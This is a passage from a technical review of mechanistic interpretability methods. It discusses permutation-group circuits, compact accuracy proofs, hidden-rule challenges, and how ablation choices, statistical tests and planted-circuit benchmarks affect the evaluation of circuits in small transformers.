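| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every effect had the same direction in both kinds of network. Using the absolute value lowered the loss in both, although Stander and colleagues had cited this effect as evidence for cosets and against the matrix account. Their interventions could have refuted the claim that a network uses the coset algorithm, but networks that cannot use it pass them just as well.

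Wu and colleagues found a structure that explains both sets of observations. The 4×4 matrices shuffle a set of five evenly spaced vectors among themselves. A neuron's input weight for a rearrangement g depends on where ρ(g) sends one of these vectors, b, measured along a fixed direction a:

weight for g = a · ρ(g)b

This weight is a combination of the matrix's entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. It is also the same for all rearrangements that send b to the same vector, and those rearrangements form a coset. Wu and colleagues proved that any pattern of weights with both properties has this form.

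Both earlier teams had therefore described individual neurons correctly without fully explaining how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not shown how ReLU neurons could multiply matrices, and the account by Stander and colleagues allowed many possible output weights. The new account also explained why networks learn one set of 4×4 matrices much more often than another, a puzzle from the first paper. The more common set shuffles as few as five vectors, which takes 25 neurons, while the other needs at least ten vectors and 100 neurons.

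Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, cite this dispute as a reason to keep reviewing interpretability papers after publication, since both conflicting papers had passed peer review. They say the results could not be compared partly because the methods were inconsistent. This seems a little unfair, because Stander and colleagues had deliberately recreated the earlier setup, which made it much easier for a third team to reconcile the results.

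### Turning an explanation into a proof

The ablations had supported both original accounts. Wu and colleagues tested their own account with a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The method uses an explanation of a model to prove a minimum accuracy for that model.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their explanation is that one attention head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

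The proofs rely on a program that reads a model's weights and returns a lower bound on its accuracy, which holds even if the explanation is wrong. The program calculates how far the explained part of the model puts the right answer ahead, then assumes that the rest reduces this lead as much as possible. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 logits. If the unexplained parts could reduce the lead by at most 4, the program counts the input as correct. If they could reduce it by 6, the program counts it as wrong, even if the actual reduction is only 0.1. Mean and resampling ablation are less strict because they replace unexplained activations with fairly typical values.

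Running the model on every input proves its accuracy, but takes about 140 trillion operations. A good explanation shortens the proof by letting it cover many inputs at once. Gross and colleagues first used only the fact that the model's computation splits into attention, copying and a direct path from input to output. This proof guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3% with about 34 million operations. When they also used how attention depends on a number's size, the proof took only about 2 million operations, but the guaranteed accuracy fell to 70.2%. Some proofs that further simplified the model guaranteed less than 30%.

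Unlike causal scrubbing, this method penalises the empty claim that the whole model matters, because that claim requires the longest proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to assess accuracy and simplicity together.

A low guarantee can mean that the explanation is missing something, but it can also result from repeated worst-case assumptions. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why small errors don't build up in a network, which would make the method hard to apply to larger models. The guarantees did partly track the quality of the explanation, since for a given type of proof, models whose attention more closely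 matched the simple description tended to get higher guarantees.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on permutations, all of which were almost perfectly accurate. Their proof based on cosets guaranteed a minimum accuracy of 0% for every network. The proof based on their own explanation of the networks guaranteed 50.4% on average, and took about a third of the time needed to run every input. The guaranteed minimum was near 100% for roughly half the networks and 0% for most of the others.

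The failures led Wu and colleagues to inspect the networks, and they found that 45 of the 100 did not fit their account. In some, the supposedly fixed direction *a* varied between neurons, and in others some of the necessary pairs of vectors were missing. Yet all 100 had the properties the two earlier teams reported, so someone who checked only for those properties would have concluded that one explanation covered them all.

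The 0% guarantee for cosets is weaker evidence against that account than it appears, because Wu and colleagues had to decide how to turn an informal account into a program, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh. They also report no useful guarantee from the matrix account, but give figures only for cosets. A high guarantee supports an explanation much more strongly than a low one refutes it. Interventions in this case are better at refuting an explanation than supporting it, so the two methods complement each other.

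### Challenges with hidden answers

All of these researchers knew what task their networks performed because they had chosen it. Casper argued that this made interpretability look easier than it is. In February 2023 he published two trained networks, kept their labelling rules secret, and challenged readers to recover the rules and explain how the networks worked. He and Nanda offered to donate $750 to charity for each solution.

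The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes, with about 96% accuracy on new images. The second, a one-layer transformer, sorted pairs of whole numbers into two classes, with about 97% accuracy on pairs it had not trained on. Casper gave a few hints, including that a single sentence could describe the rule for classifying the images.

A team worked on both challenges during a hackathon. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges EIS VII* presents their solution to the first, which they describe as confirmed. After the hackathon, one member added interventions and causal scrubbing tests, so the evidence covers the mechanism as well as the rule.

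The team's follow-up on the transformer, also titled *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges EIS VII*, explained how the network assigns its labels but did not find Casper's rule. It argued that nobody could feasibly recover the rule from the network because the network had never learned it. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper counted the challenge as solved "with some reservations".

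Recovering the image rule was impressive because the answer was hidden, so researchers could not fit an explanation to what they already knew. But the hidden rule describes the training labels, and a network that is right 97% of the time must be computing something slightly different. A correct explanation of the network can therefore fail to match the hidden rule. Casper wanted this complication because real models rarely implement a neat program. Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by building a known circuit into the weights.

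Others have continued the format. Acelas's *Capture the Flag Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* set three problems with automatic scoring on a held-out test set, and Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offered a new small network most months in 2026. Automatic scoring on a test set can check whether an entrant has worked out what a network computes, but people still have to judge the explanation of how the network computes it.

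## How scores change with the researcher's choices

Outside small models with exact tasks, much of the evidence for circuits consists of ablation scores, which depend heavily on how the researcher runs the test. Miller and colleagues list six choices:

- granularity: the units into which the researcher divides the model, such as layers, attention heads, neurons or SAE features
- component: whole outputs (nodes), single connections (edges) or entire routes (paths)
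- replacement value: zero, an average, random noise, or the value from another prompt
- token positions: whether to ablate at every token or only at particular ones
- direction: whether to destroy the signal or restore it
- set: whether to change the circuit or everything else

The researcher also has to choose a metric, such as accuracy or logit difference. Two options for each of these seven choices would already give 128 possible tests.

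Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same combination:

| Subject of the study | Units | Component | Replacement value | Tokens | Direction and set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Nodes | Original prompt | All | Restore the circuit |
| Factual recall | Layers | Nodes | Original prompt | Chosen | Restore the circuit |
| IOI | Heads | Nodes | Average | Chosen | Ablate everything else |
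| Automated circuit search | Heads, MLPs | Edges | Altered prompt | All | Ablate everything else |
| Docstrings | Heads | Nodes | Altered prompt | All | Ablate everything else |
| Greater-than | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Altered prompt | All | Ablate everything else |
| Sports players | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Altered prompt | Chosen | Ablate everything else |

(Miller and colleagues' own table classes the docstring test as restoring the circuit, but their appendix describes it as ablating everything else, which matches the original post.)

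The IOI and docstring studies described particular connections at particular tokens but tested whole heads. Miller and colleagues argue that researchers who describe a circuit as a set of edges should test it by ablating edges, at the token positions they specified. They see no single correct option for most of the other choices.

### Re-scoring three circuits

The IOI circuit originally scored 87% of the full model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at the specified tokens, which is the test closest to the original claim, the median score was well over 100%. Replacing activations with values from other prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, but the difference was statistically clear only for nodes. Some scores fell below 0%, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

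A circuit scores above 100% when the ablated parts of the model lower the correct name's logit more than they raise it, as happens when the IOI circuit leaves out its Negative Name Movers. A circuit that scores 150% is as far from the model's behaviour as one that scores 50%.

The score also depends on whether the researcher averages across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's result by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 6, and the circuit's are 3 and 4. The averages are equal, so the circuit scores 100% if the researcher averages first. If the researcher scores each prompt first, the results are 300% and 67%, which average 183%. The original study averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they scored each prompt first.

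Scoring each prompt separately also produces extreme values when the full model's logit difference between the two names is close to zero. If that difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 3, the score is 30,000%. Several IOI prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores also varied apart from these outliers, with the middle half of prompts spanning up to 50 percentage points.

The IOI score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the averages, and it was higher when the sentence began "When John and Mary" than when it began "When Mary and John".

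For the docstring circuit, the type of replacement mattered most when Miller and colleagues ablated edges. Replacing activations with averages gave far higher scores than replacing them with values from other prompts. They thought Heimersheim and Janiak would have trusted their circuit more after testing it with averages, and much less after testing it with values from other prompts. The score also dropped sharply when Miller and colleagues kept the circuit only at its specified tokens, which suggests that some of the computation happens at other tokens.

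The sports-player circuit came from a study of how Pythia-2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When the ablation used values from other prompts, the circuit's accuracy was 0%, compared with 33% for guessing. The other prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, so the ablation supplied evidence for a wrong answer. Accuracy was much higher when the ablation used averages. Neither result refutes the original study. Its goal was to locate where the model recalls the fact, and it did not claim to have found a whole circuit.

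Chan had warned that an average can hide failures on individual prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the inputs on which a circuit's predictions differed most from the full model's. The IOI and docstring circuits both failed to match the model on some ordinary examples of their tasks.

### When a different ablation tests a different task

Some of this variation arises because different ablations test different abilities. Zero ablation of the rest of the model tests whether the IOI circuit can work out both that a name should come next and which name it should be. Replacing the rest of the model's activations with their average over similar sentences already supplies the information that a name comes next, so it tests only whether the circuit can identify the right name. In the comments on their post, Miller and colleagues agreed with a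 reader that this depends on which texts the researcher averages over, since an average over general web text would not supply that information.

Miller and colleagues showed that the choice of ablation matters, using tiny transformers that a program called Tracr had compiled from known algorithms. One model computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, but substituting the edge's value from another input preserves it.

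The ACDC paper, which introduced an automated circuit search, had counted this edge as part of the correct circuit. Its search methods replaced activations with values from other inputs, so leaving out the edge did no harm, but the benchmark counted the omission as an error. Miller and colleagues instead defined the correct circuit using the same kind of replacement as the searches. All three search methods they tested, two of which they had adapted to work on edges, then recovered this circuit perfectly.

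A low score under one ablation and a high score under another can therefore both be correct if the ablations test different things. This doesn't justify variation caused by the order of averaging or the number of prompts averaged, because neither changes what the circuit has to do.

### Finding different components

The same kinds of choice also affect which components researchers find. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two ways of altering a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". One replaces the landmark with another, such as the Colosseum, and the other adds strong random noise to the landmark's embeddings.

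An influential study had used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda tested this with 145 pairs of prompts. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak from replacing the landmark in the prompt. The original study had also patched several neighbouring layers together. With noise, patching five layers together gave a peak 1.75 times as high as the sum of their separate effects, so part of the peak may come from interactions between layers.

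On the IOI task, Zhang and Nanda found evidence that noise disrupts the model in ways unrelated to the missing information. The Name Mover heads normally give the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. They attended to the new right answer in the same way when the researchers swapped the names, but gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other when the researchers added noise. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads then recovered only 49% of the logit difference, compared with 104% after a swap. Noise also made one head that helps with the task appear to hurt it.

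On some arithmetic tasks in another model, replacing tokens gave a sharper peak than adding noise did, so noise doesn't always exaggerate how concentrated a computation is. Still, Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens wherever a suitable alternative exists, because the model could plausibly receive the altered prompt.

Zhang and Nanda also recommend measuring logit difference instead of probability, because probability can miss components that work against the right answer. In one experiment, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 after the swap, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. They counted a head as important only if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which for a harmful head meant lowering the probability by about 0.027. One of the two Negative Name Movers lowered it by 0.022, so it was missed. They detected both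 heads when they used logit difference, which has no lower limit.

The choice of word to alter also mattered. Altering the second "John" missed most of the Name Movers, while altering the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three with almost every technique. These experiments trace different information through the model, so a head that appears in only one of them is not necessarily a false positive. Zhang and Nanda suggest trying several alterations.

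### Optimising the replacement value

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, tried to make the replacement value less arbitrary. In their account, ablation can harm a model by deleting information it needs or by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. Only the harm from deletion shows how much the model relies on the component.

Suppose a head outputs 0 on 90% of sentences and 10 on the rest, and later layers respond to any value above 0.5 as they would to 10. The head's mean output is 1, so under mean ablation the later layers respond to every sentence as if the head had output 10, which is wrong for 90% of sentences. Resampling, which substitutes the head's output on another random sentence, is wrong 18% of the time. The best constant, 0, is wrong only 10% of the time. All three replacements remove the head's information about the sentence,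 but mean ablation and resampling cause more errors in later layers than the best constant does.

Optimal ablation searches for the best constant by gradient descent:

optimal value = the constant a that minimises the average loss when the component outputs a on every input

The loss here measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the full model's. No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average loss than the best single value. Resampling, for instance, averages the loss over many values, none of which has a lower average loss than the best one.

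For the typical head or MLP on the IOI task, optimal ablation caused 33% as much loss as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation. Li and Janson conclude that most of the damage from the other three methods came from spoofing.

Optimal ablation also made the circuits that people had found by hand look much better. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the hand-found IOI circuit. With the other replacement methods, automatically chosen circuits with fewer edges had 84–85% less loss than the hand-found one. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation because the hand-found circuits came from careful study of the model. This argument is partly circular, because a faithfulness score is supposed to test whether such circuits are good.

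The method gives a sensible lower bound on how much a component matters. It seems less suitable as the only test of a circuit, because the fitted constants may help the remaining components work in ways they normally don't. The constants are the same for every sentence, so they can't contain information about which name is right, but they could still steer the model towards a better way of choosing between names.

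### How much circuits vary

Automated searches let researchers repeat an analysis many times and see how much the circuit changes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treated a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts, much like an average from a survey.

When each edge's effect in GPT-2 small was measured exactly, one prompt at a time, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, a fast approximation that uses the slope of the output, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Researchers who use this approximation therefore need more prompts to rank the edges reliably.

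The team then created 100 new datasets for each task by drawing prompts at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and ran the search on each. They measured the similarity of two circuits by their overlap:

overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one of them

The average overlap was 56% across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 72% of their edges. Circuits from newly generated prompts overlapped by 79% on average. The difference may arise because sampling with replacement leaves out about 37% of the original prompts each time, so each dataset is less varied.

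Changing the search settings had larger effects. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, some circuits overlapped with the reference circuit for the same task by only 7–9%. But these circuits had at most 33 edges, so a few edges could change the overlap a lot. The model's IOI circuits also disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Few researchers would have accepted these IOI circuits as explanations, so they are weak evidence about how stable a good circuit is.

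Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 80% across at least 100 resampled datasets. They also warn that overlap counts every edge equally, so a circuit with low overlap could still have a stable core if only its other edges change between resamples.

### 15,840 analyses of one behaviour

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices together to see whether the conclusions would change. Because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work, Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts using the same software would submit compatible accounts.

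Mahale's plan, fixed in advance, studied the IOI task in GPT-2 small using combinations of search objectives, ablation methods, altered prompts, metrics, size thresholds, prompt wordings and random seeds, all with options from published software. One search objective crashed every time. Of the remaining 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program then described each circuit as lying mainly in early, middle or late layers, and as sparse, moderate or distributed.

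The two most common statements contradict each other. According to 41.1% of the analyses, the behaviour depends on a distributed circuit in early layers, while 28.5% point to a sparse circuit in late layers. The chance that two randomly chosen analyses give different statements is approximately:

1 − (0.411² + 0.285² + the squared shares of the other seven statements) = 73.2%

With nine statements, this figure could not have been much higher than 89%. Mahale then calculated how often the statements would still differ if all analysts agreed on one of the choices:

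| What the analysts have in common | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

Using the same metric reduces conflict more than agreeing on any other choice in the plan, but most pairs still conflict. The seed, which only determines which prompts the analysis samples, hardly matters here. This is compatible with Méloux and colleagues' results, because a different sample can change many edges without moving the circuit from early to late layers.

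Circuit size affects scores much more than any of the planned choices do. Size was a result of the analysis, and ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. About 60% of the circuits had either 10 or 10,000 edges.

The differences in size also largely explain Mahale's median overlap of only 4%. In 47% of pairs, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other. Such a pair can't overlap by more than 4% even if the larger circuit contains every edge of the smaller one. The low median is good evidence that analysts would disagree about a circuit's size, but weak evidence that they would choose different edges for circuits of similar size.

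The 27.5% figure for circuits of equal size is more informative, but it averages over large and small circuits, which gave very different results. All circuits with 5,000 or more edges produced the same statement, while about 45% of equal-sized pairs of smaller circuits produced different statements.

Equal-sized circuits were still more consistent than random sets of edges, for which 42.3% of pairs led to different statements, so the searches found some real structure. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, random sets were more consistent, but they are a poor baseline at that size because a random set of 1,000 edges touches every head and MLP in the model and therefore always leads to the same statement.

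Mahale studied only one model and one task, and by August 2026 had planned but not run a replication on Pythia-160M. The size rule also excluded 52% of the analyses, including 78% of those that measured how well the circuit performs alone but only 0.3% of those that measured how much performance falls without the circuit. As a result, just over half of the remaining analyses used the second metric, instead of the planned quarter. The exact percentages could therefore change considerably under another rule, but the disagreement among smaller circuits of equal size is too large to dismiss.

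### Different circuits for the same mechanism

Circuits with different edges may still describe the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The model is given a sequence such as "A B C D", some unrelated words, and then "A B C", and should predict "D". They varied only the frequency of the words, using four bands from rare to common, plus a mixture. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

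In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped by 37% on average, but circuits from separate runs on the same band overlapped by only 39%. Most of the difference between bands therefore had nothing to do with word frequency. A researcher who ran the search only once per band could not have made this comparison, and could easily have reported that models process rare and common words through separate mechanisms.

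To test what the differing edges do, Bayat Makou and colleagues then started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. The added edges improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81–97% as much as on their own. If they performed a computation specific to rare words, they should have helped mainly with rare words. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three conditions recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy.

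A small difference in the prompts can change which route ACDC keeps, probably because the model has several routes that can do the same job. Once ACDC has removed one, it has to keep another.

The lack of specialisation in the Pythia models is probably not just a failure of the tests, because the tests detected specialisation in a control experiment. The team trained small transformers to answer either by copying from the prompt or by recalling a memorised pairing, depending on a cue. In six of the models, ablations showed that the two methods relied on different components. When the team ran the same tests on these models, edges specific to one method gave no benefit on the other.

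The circuits were not fully interchangeable, though. In the largest model, circuits from the rarer words scored 92.1% on the more common words, but circuits from the more common words scored only 71.7% on the rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the rare-word circuits being larger. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the gap reversed in four of the five models, which supports their explanation.

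Mahale rejected the idea that the IOI circuits might also be interchangeable, because they succeeded on different prompts. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, hardly more than expected by chance given their accuracy. But the smallest circuits were right only about half the time, no better than guessing between two names, so their disagreements can't show whether they use the same mechanism. Larger circuits reached 95% accuracy and agreed on up to 92% of prompts, compared with about 90.5% expected by chance. Their few errors mostly fell on different prompts, but two incomplete copies of one mechanism could also produce that pattern.

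The search methods may explain some of the conflict. Mahale used edge attribution patching and related approximations. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried one of these on the copying task. In their four larger models, it recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC recovered 79–99% with the same number of edges. Poor circuits can differ in more ways than good ones, so Mahale's results may reflect these search methods more than GPT-2.

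Bayat Makou and colleagues also compared keeping nodes with keeping edges. Keeping every outgoing connection from the components in the shared core gave accuracy 22 to 85 percentage points higher than keeping only the selected edges. In the IOI study, by contrast, ablating edges instead of nodes had raised the score, so researchers can't convert one kind of score into the other with a simple correction. Keeping the edges that appeared in most of the repeated runs was a more useful remedy for unstable circuits, and raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

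## Statistical tests, random circuits and models with known answers

A circuit's faithfulness score is hard to judge without knowing how random circuits of the same size score. Suppose a circuit with 5% of a model's edges recovers 60% of its logit difference. This result is impressive if random circuits recover about 2%, but not if they recover 55%. Random circuits can score well when the test leaves much of the model intact, or when the replacement values already contain part of the answer.

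A researcher can draw 100 random circuits of the same size and count how many the proposed circuit beats. To show at the usual 5% threshold that it would beat more than 90% of all such circuits, it has to beat at least 96 of the 100. A circuit that beats exactly 90% of all such circuits would, by luck, beat 95 or more in a sample of 100 about 5.8% of the time, and 96 or more about 2.4% of the time.

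In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, a mostly academic team, applied tests of this kind to six circuits. Four came from trained models: the IOI circuit, the docstring circuit, a simplified version of the greater-than circuit, and an induction circuit that an automated search found in a two-layer model. The other two came from models that Tracr compiled from known programs, one for reversing a sequence and one for computing the fraction of characters that are "x".

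### Three strict tests

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, which the researcher rejects only if the data would be unlikely under it. In the three strict tests, the null hypothesis favours the circuit, so rejecting it is evidence against the circuit.

The null hypothesis of the equivalence test is that the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to score higher on a random prompt, which Shi and colleagues defined as a 40% to 60% chance for the circuit. Rejecting it means concluding that one of the two scores higher more than 60% of the time. The test ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that scores 0.001 below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scores 10 above it on half the prompts and 10 below it on the rest would pass.

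The independence test's null hypothesis is that the model's scores with the circuit knocked out are unrelated to the full model's scores. The researchers measure the relationship across prompts, then repeatedly shuffle the full model's scores and measure it again. If the real relationship is stronger than nearly all the shuffled ones, they reject the hypothesis and conclude that some information about the task survives outside the circuit.

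For minimality, the null hypothesis is that a given edge matters. To measure how much removing an unnecessary edge changes the score, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit and removed one of the new edges, repeating this 1,000 to 10,000 times. The hypothesis holds if removing the given edge changes the score more than removing an added edge does in over 90% of cases. Rejecting it for even one edge means that the circuit contains an unnecessary edge.

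| Circuit | Prompts on which it beats the model | Equivalent? | Independent? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversal | Identical scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tracr, fraction of "x" | Identical scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Induction | 3% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Docstring | 10% | No | No | Yes |
| IOI | 24% | No | No | No |
| Greater-than | 7% | No | No | No |

The Tracr circuits are equivalent to their models by design, so the researchers did not need to run the equivalence test on them. For the IOI circuit, the equivalence result depends on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues used a different ablation and got a median score above 100%, which would mean the circuit outperformed the model on most prompts.

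The induction circuit's passes on the independence and minimality tests are weaker evidence than they seem. Its dataset had only 40 passages, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real flaw, so passing independence may partly reflect a lack of data. The automated search had already discarded edges that made little difference, which is close to what the minimality test checks.

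It is unclear whether the docstring circuit is minimal. The main text counts it as minimal but also says that a few of its edges can be removed without reducing faithfulness. According to an appendix, fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from the added ones, and only the induction and Tracr circuits pass.

The failures of minimality are easier to interpret because the researchers then removed the least important edges. They could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and about 50% from the greater-than circuit with little effect, so many of the edges in those diagrams are not part of the mechanism.

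### Looser tests against random circuits

Shi and colleagues also ran two tests in which rejecting the null hypothesis supports the circuit. The null hypothesis for sufficiency is that the circuit beats fewer than 90% of random circuits on faithfulness. The docstring and induction circuits were significantly better than random circuits with 30% of the model's edges, and the IOI and greater-than circuits were better even than random circuits with 90% of the edges.

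A random circuit with 90% of a model's edges will usually lack something essential, so beating one is less remarkable than it sounds. If each edge has a 90% chance of being included, a random circuit contains all of a particular set of 50 edges only 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, of the time. The result shows that the proposed circuit contains edges that work together, but it could still omit a good deal.

Beating random circuits is a minimum requirement for a circuit claim, because random circuits can be a very weak baseline. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, scored random circuits of many sizes on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Judging by its reported figures, random circuits with up to half of the model's edges recovered, on average, almost none of the logit difference.

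For partial necessity, the null hypothesis is that knocking out the circuit does more damage than knocking out a random circuit at most 90% of the time. Shi and colleagues rejected this hypothesis for all four trained circuits when they drew the random circuits from the rest of the model. When they drew random circuits of the same size from anywhere in the model, they could no longer reject it for the docstring circuit.

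In this test, replacing only the activations in the IOI or greater-than circuit with their values from an altered prompt did more damage than replacing every activation in the model. When every activation is replaced, the model responds as it would to the altered prompt, but mixing activations from two prompts can move the output further from the original. The effect disappeared under zero ablation. Shi and colleagues concluded that damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit.

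### Models with a planted circuit

None of these tests can show that a circuit is the true one, because nobody knows the true circuit of GPT-2. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a model around a circuit they have chosen. *Tracr* (2023) introduced its compiler partly so that researchers could test their tools on models they fully understand. It acknowledged that nobody is ever likely to compile a full language model this way.

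Compiled models also differ from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*, a MATS project, that most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero and that none of its features share dimensions. A search method could do well by exploiting this sparsity. The team therefore trained ordinary-looking transformers to contain known circuits.

They began with a program and assigned each of its steps to a component of the transformer. During training, they swapped the result of a step between two inputs in the program, made the corresponding swap in the transformer, and penalised any difference between the outputs. An existing method already did this, but it left the unassigned components unchecked. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the transformer computes:

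output = (3x + 2) + x − x

The assigned component produces 3x + 2, and two unassigned components add x and −x, which cancel. The model's answers are right, and swapping the assigned component has the right effect, but swapping either unassigned component alone changes the output. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for this, which trained the unassigned components not to affect the output.

InterpBench contains 86 models with planted circuits, including one with a simplified IOI circuit. Their weight distributions are much closer to those of normally trained models than Tracr's are. Their accuracy also changed more like that of normally trained models when the researchers ablated components that an automated search had rejected. However, some components outside the planted circuits affected the output under zero ablation. This may mean that the known answers are not entirely right, though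 zero ablation often has misleading side effects.

Earlier comparisons, which mostly used circuits found by hand, had shown no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over the model's components. On 16 of the new models, whose circuits were planted, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004).

Gupta and colleagues also found no significant difference between ACDC and a version of edge attribution patching that averages the output's slope over several points. They concluded that the two methods were equally good on these tasks, but this does not follow, because 16 models may be too few to reveal a modest difference.

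### Whether success carries over to ordinary models

InterpBench's models are tiny and each performs one task. Gupta and colleagues accept that results on them may not represent larger models, but argue that methods that fail on them will not work on the most capable models either. The MIB benchmark allows a partial check of whether results carry over to ordinary models, because Mueller and colleagues ran the same search methods on those models and on a planted IOI circuit.

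For the planted circuit, they measured how well each method ranked the true edges above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For ordinary models, they took circuits of many sizes and measured the average gap between each circuit's faithfulness and 1, so 0 is perfect. Some of their results for the IOI task were:

| How the method ranks edges | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
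|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patches every edge separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching, with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Edge attribution patching, with altered prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| As above, averaging slopes over several activation values | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

A method's success or failure on a planted circuit does not guarantee the same result elsewhere. Patching every edge separately was worse than guessing on the planted circuit but was the best method on GPT-2. Using averages worked slightly better than using altered prompts on the planted circuit but far worse on GPT-2.

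Some of the mismatch may come from the measurements. The planted circuit tests whether a method finds the right edges, while faithfulness tests whether the chosen edges reproduce the output, which the wrong edges might also do. The faithfulness test also replaced activations with values from altered prompts, which favours methods that search for edges the same way. Mueller and colleagues ran the method that patches each edge separately on fewer prompts because it is slow, and its results for single edges may not predict the effect of removing many together. The method in the last row did well on all three models, which is better evidence for it than a good result in any one column.

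MIB's other half tests whether researchers can find where a model stores a particular quantity, such as the carry in addition. Computing 17 + 25 requires carrying a one, while 30 + 47 does not. If someone has found where the model represents the carry, copying that part of the activations from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

Directions trained with distributed alignment search generally did best, and SAE features did no better than single coordinates of the activations. In Gemma-2-2B, swaps targeting a city's country produced the predicted answer 57% of the time with trained directions, 53% with single coordinates and 49% with SAE features. Like the earlier comparison with probes, this tests SAEs only on quantities chosen in advance. No method found the carry in addition in Gemma, possibly because the model does not add by carrying.

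A later competition on the same benchmark brought improvements. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several search methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well for finding circuits, and that non-linear methods made substantial gains in locating quantities. The gains from non-linear methods need careful controls, because a more flexible method can fit a more complicated relationship than the one the model uses.

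### Many explanations of one small network

Researchers who plant a circuit in a network have a known answer to check against, but other explanations may fit the same network equally well. Méloux and colleagues tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

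One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks for "A but not B" and for "B but not A", and outputs 1 if either is true. The two always give the same answer but use different intermediate quantities. For each algorithm, the researchers looked for neurons in the network that could represent those quantities, swapped their activations between inputs, and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. In total, 159 ways of matching the network to an algorithm passed this test perfectly, including some for each of the two algorithms.

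They also ran every possible part of the network on its own. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly, and each had on average about 536 interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. That gives over 45,000 explanations, but this total exaggerates the disagreement, because a circuit with one spare connection can count as new and the interpretations only had to fit the activations. The 159 matches are more troubling because they also passed intervention tests.

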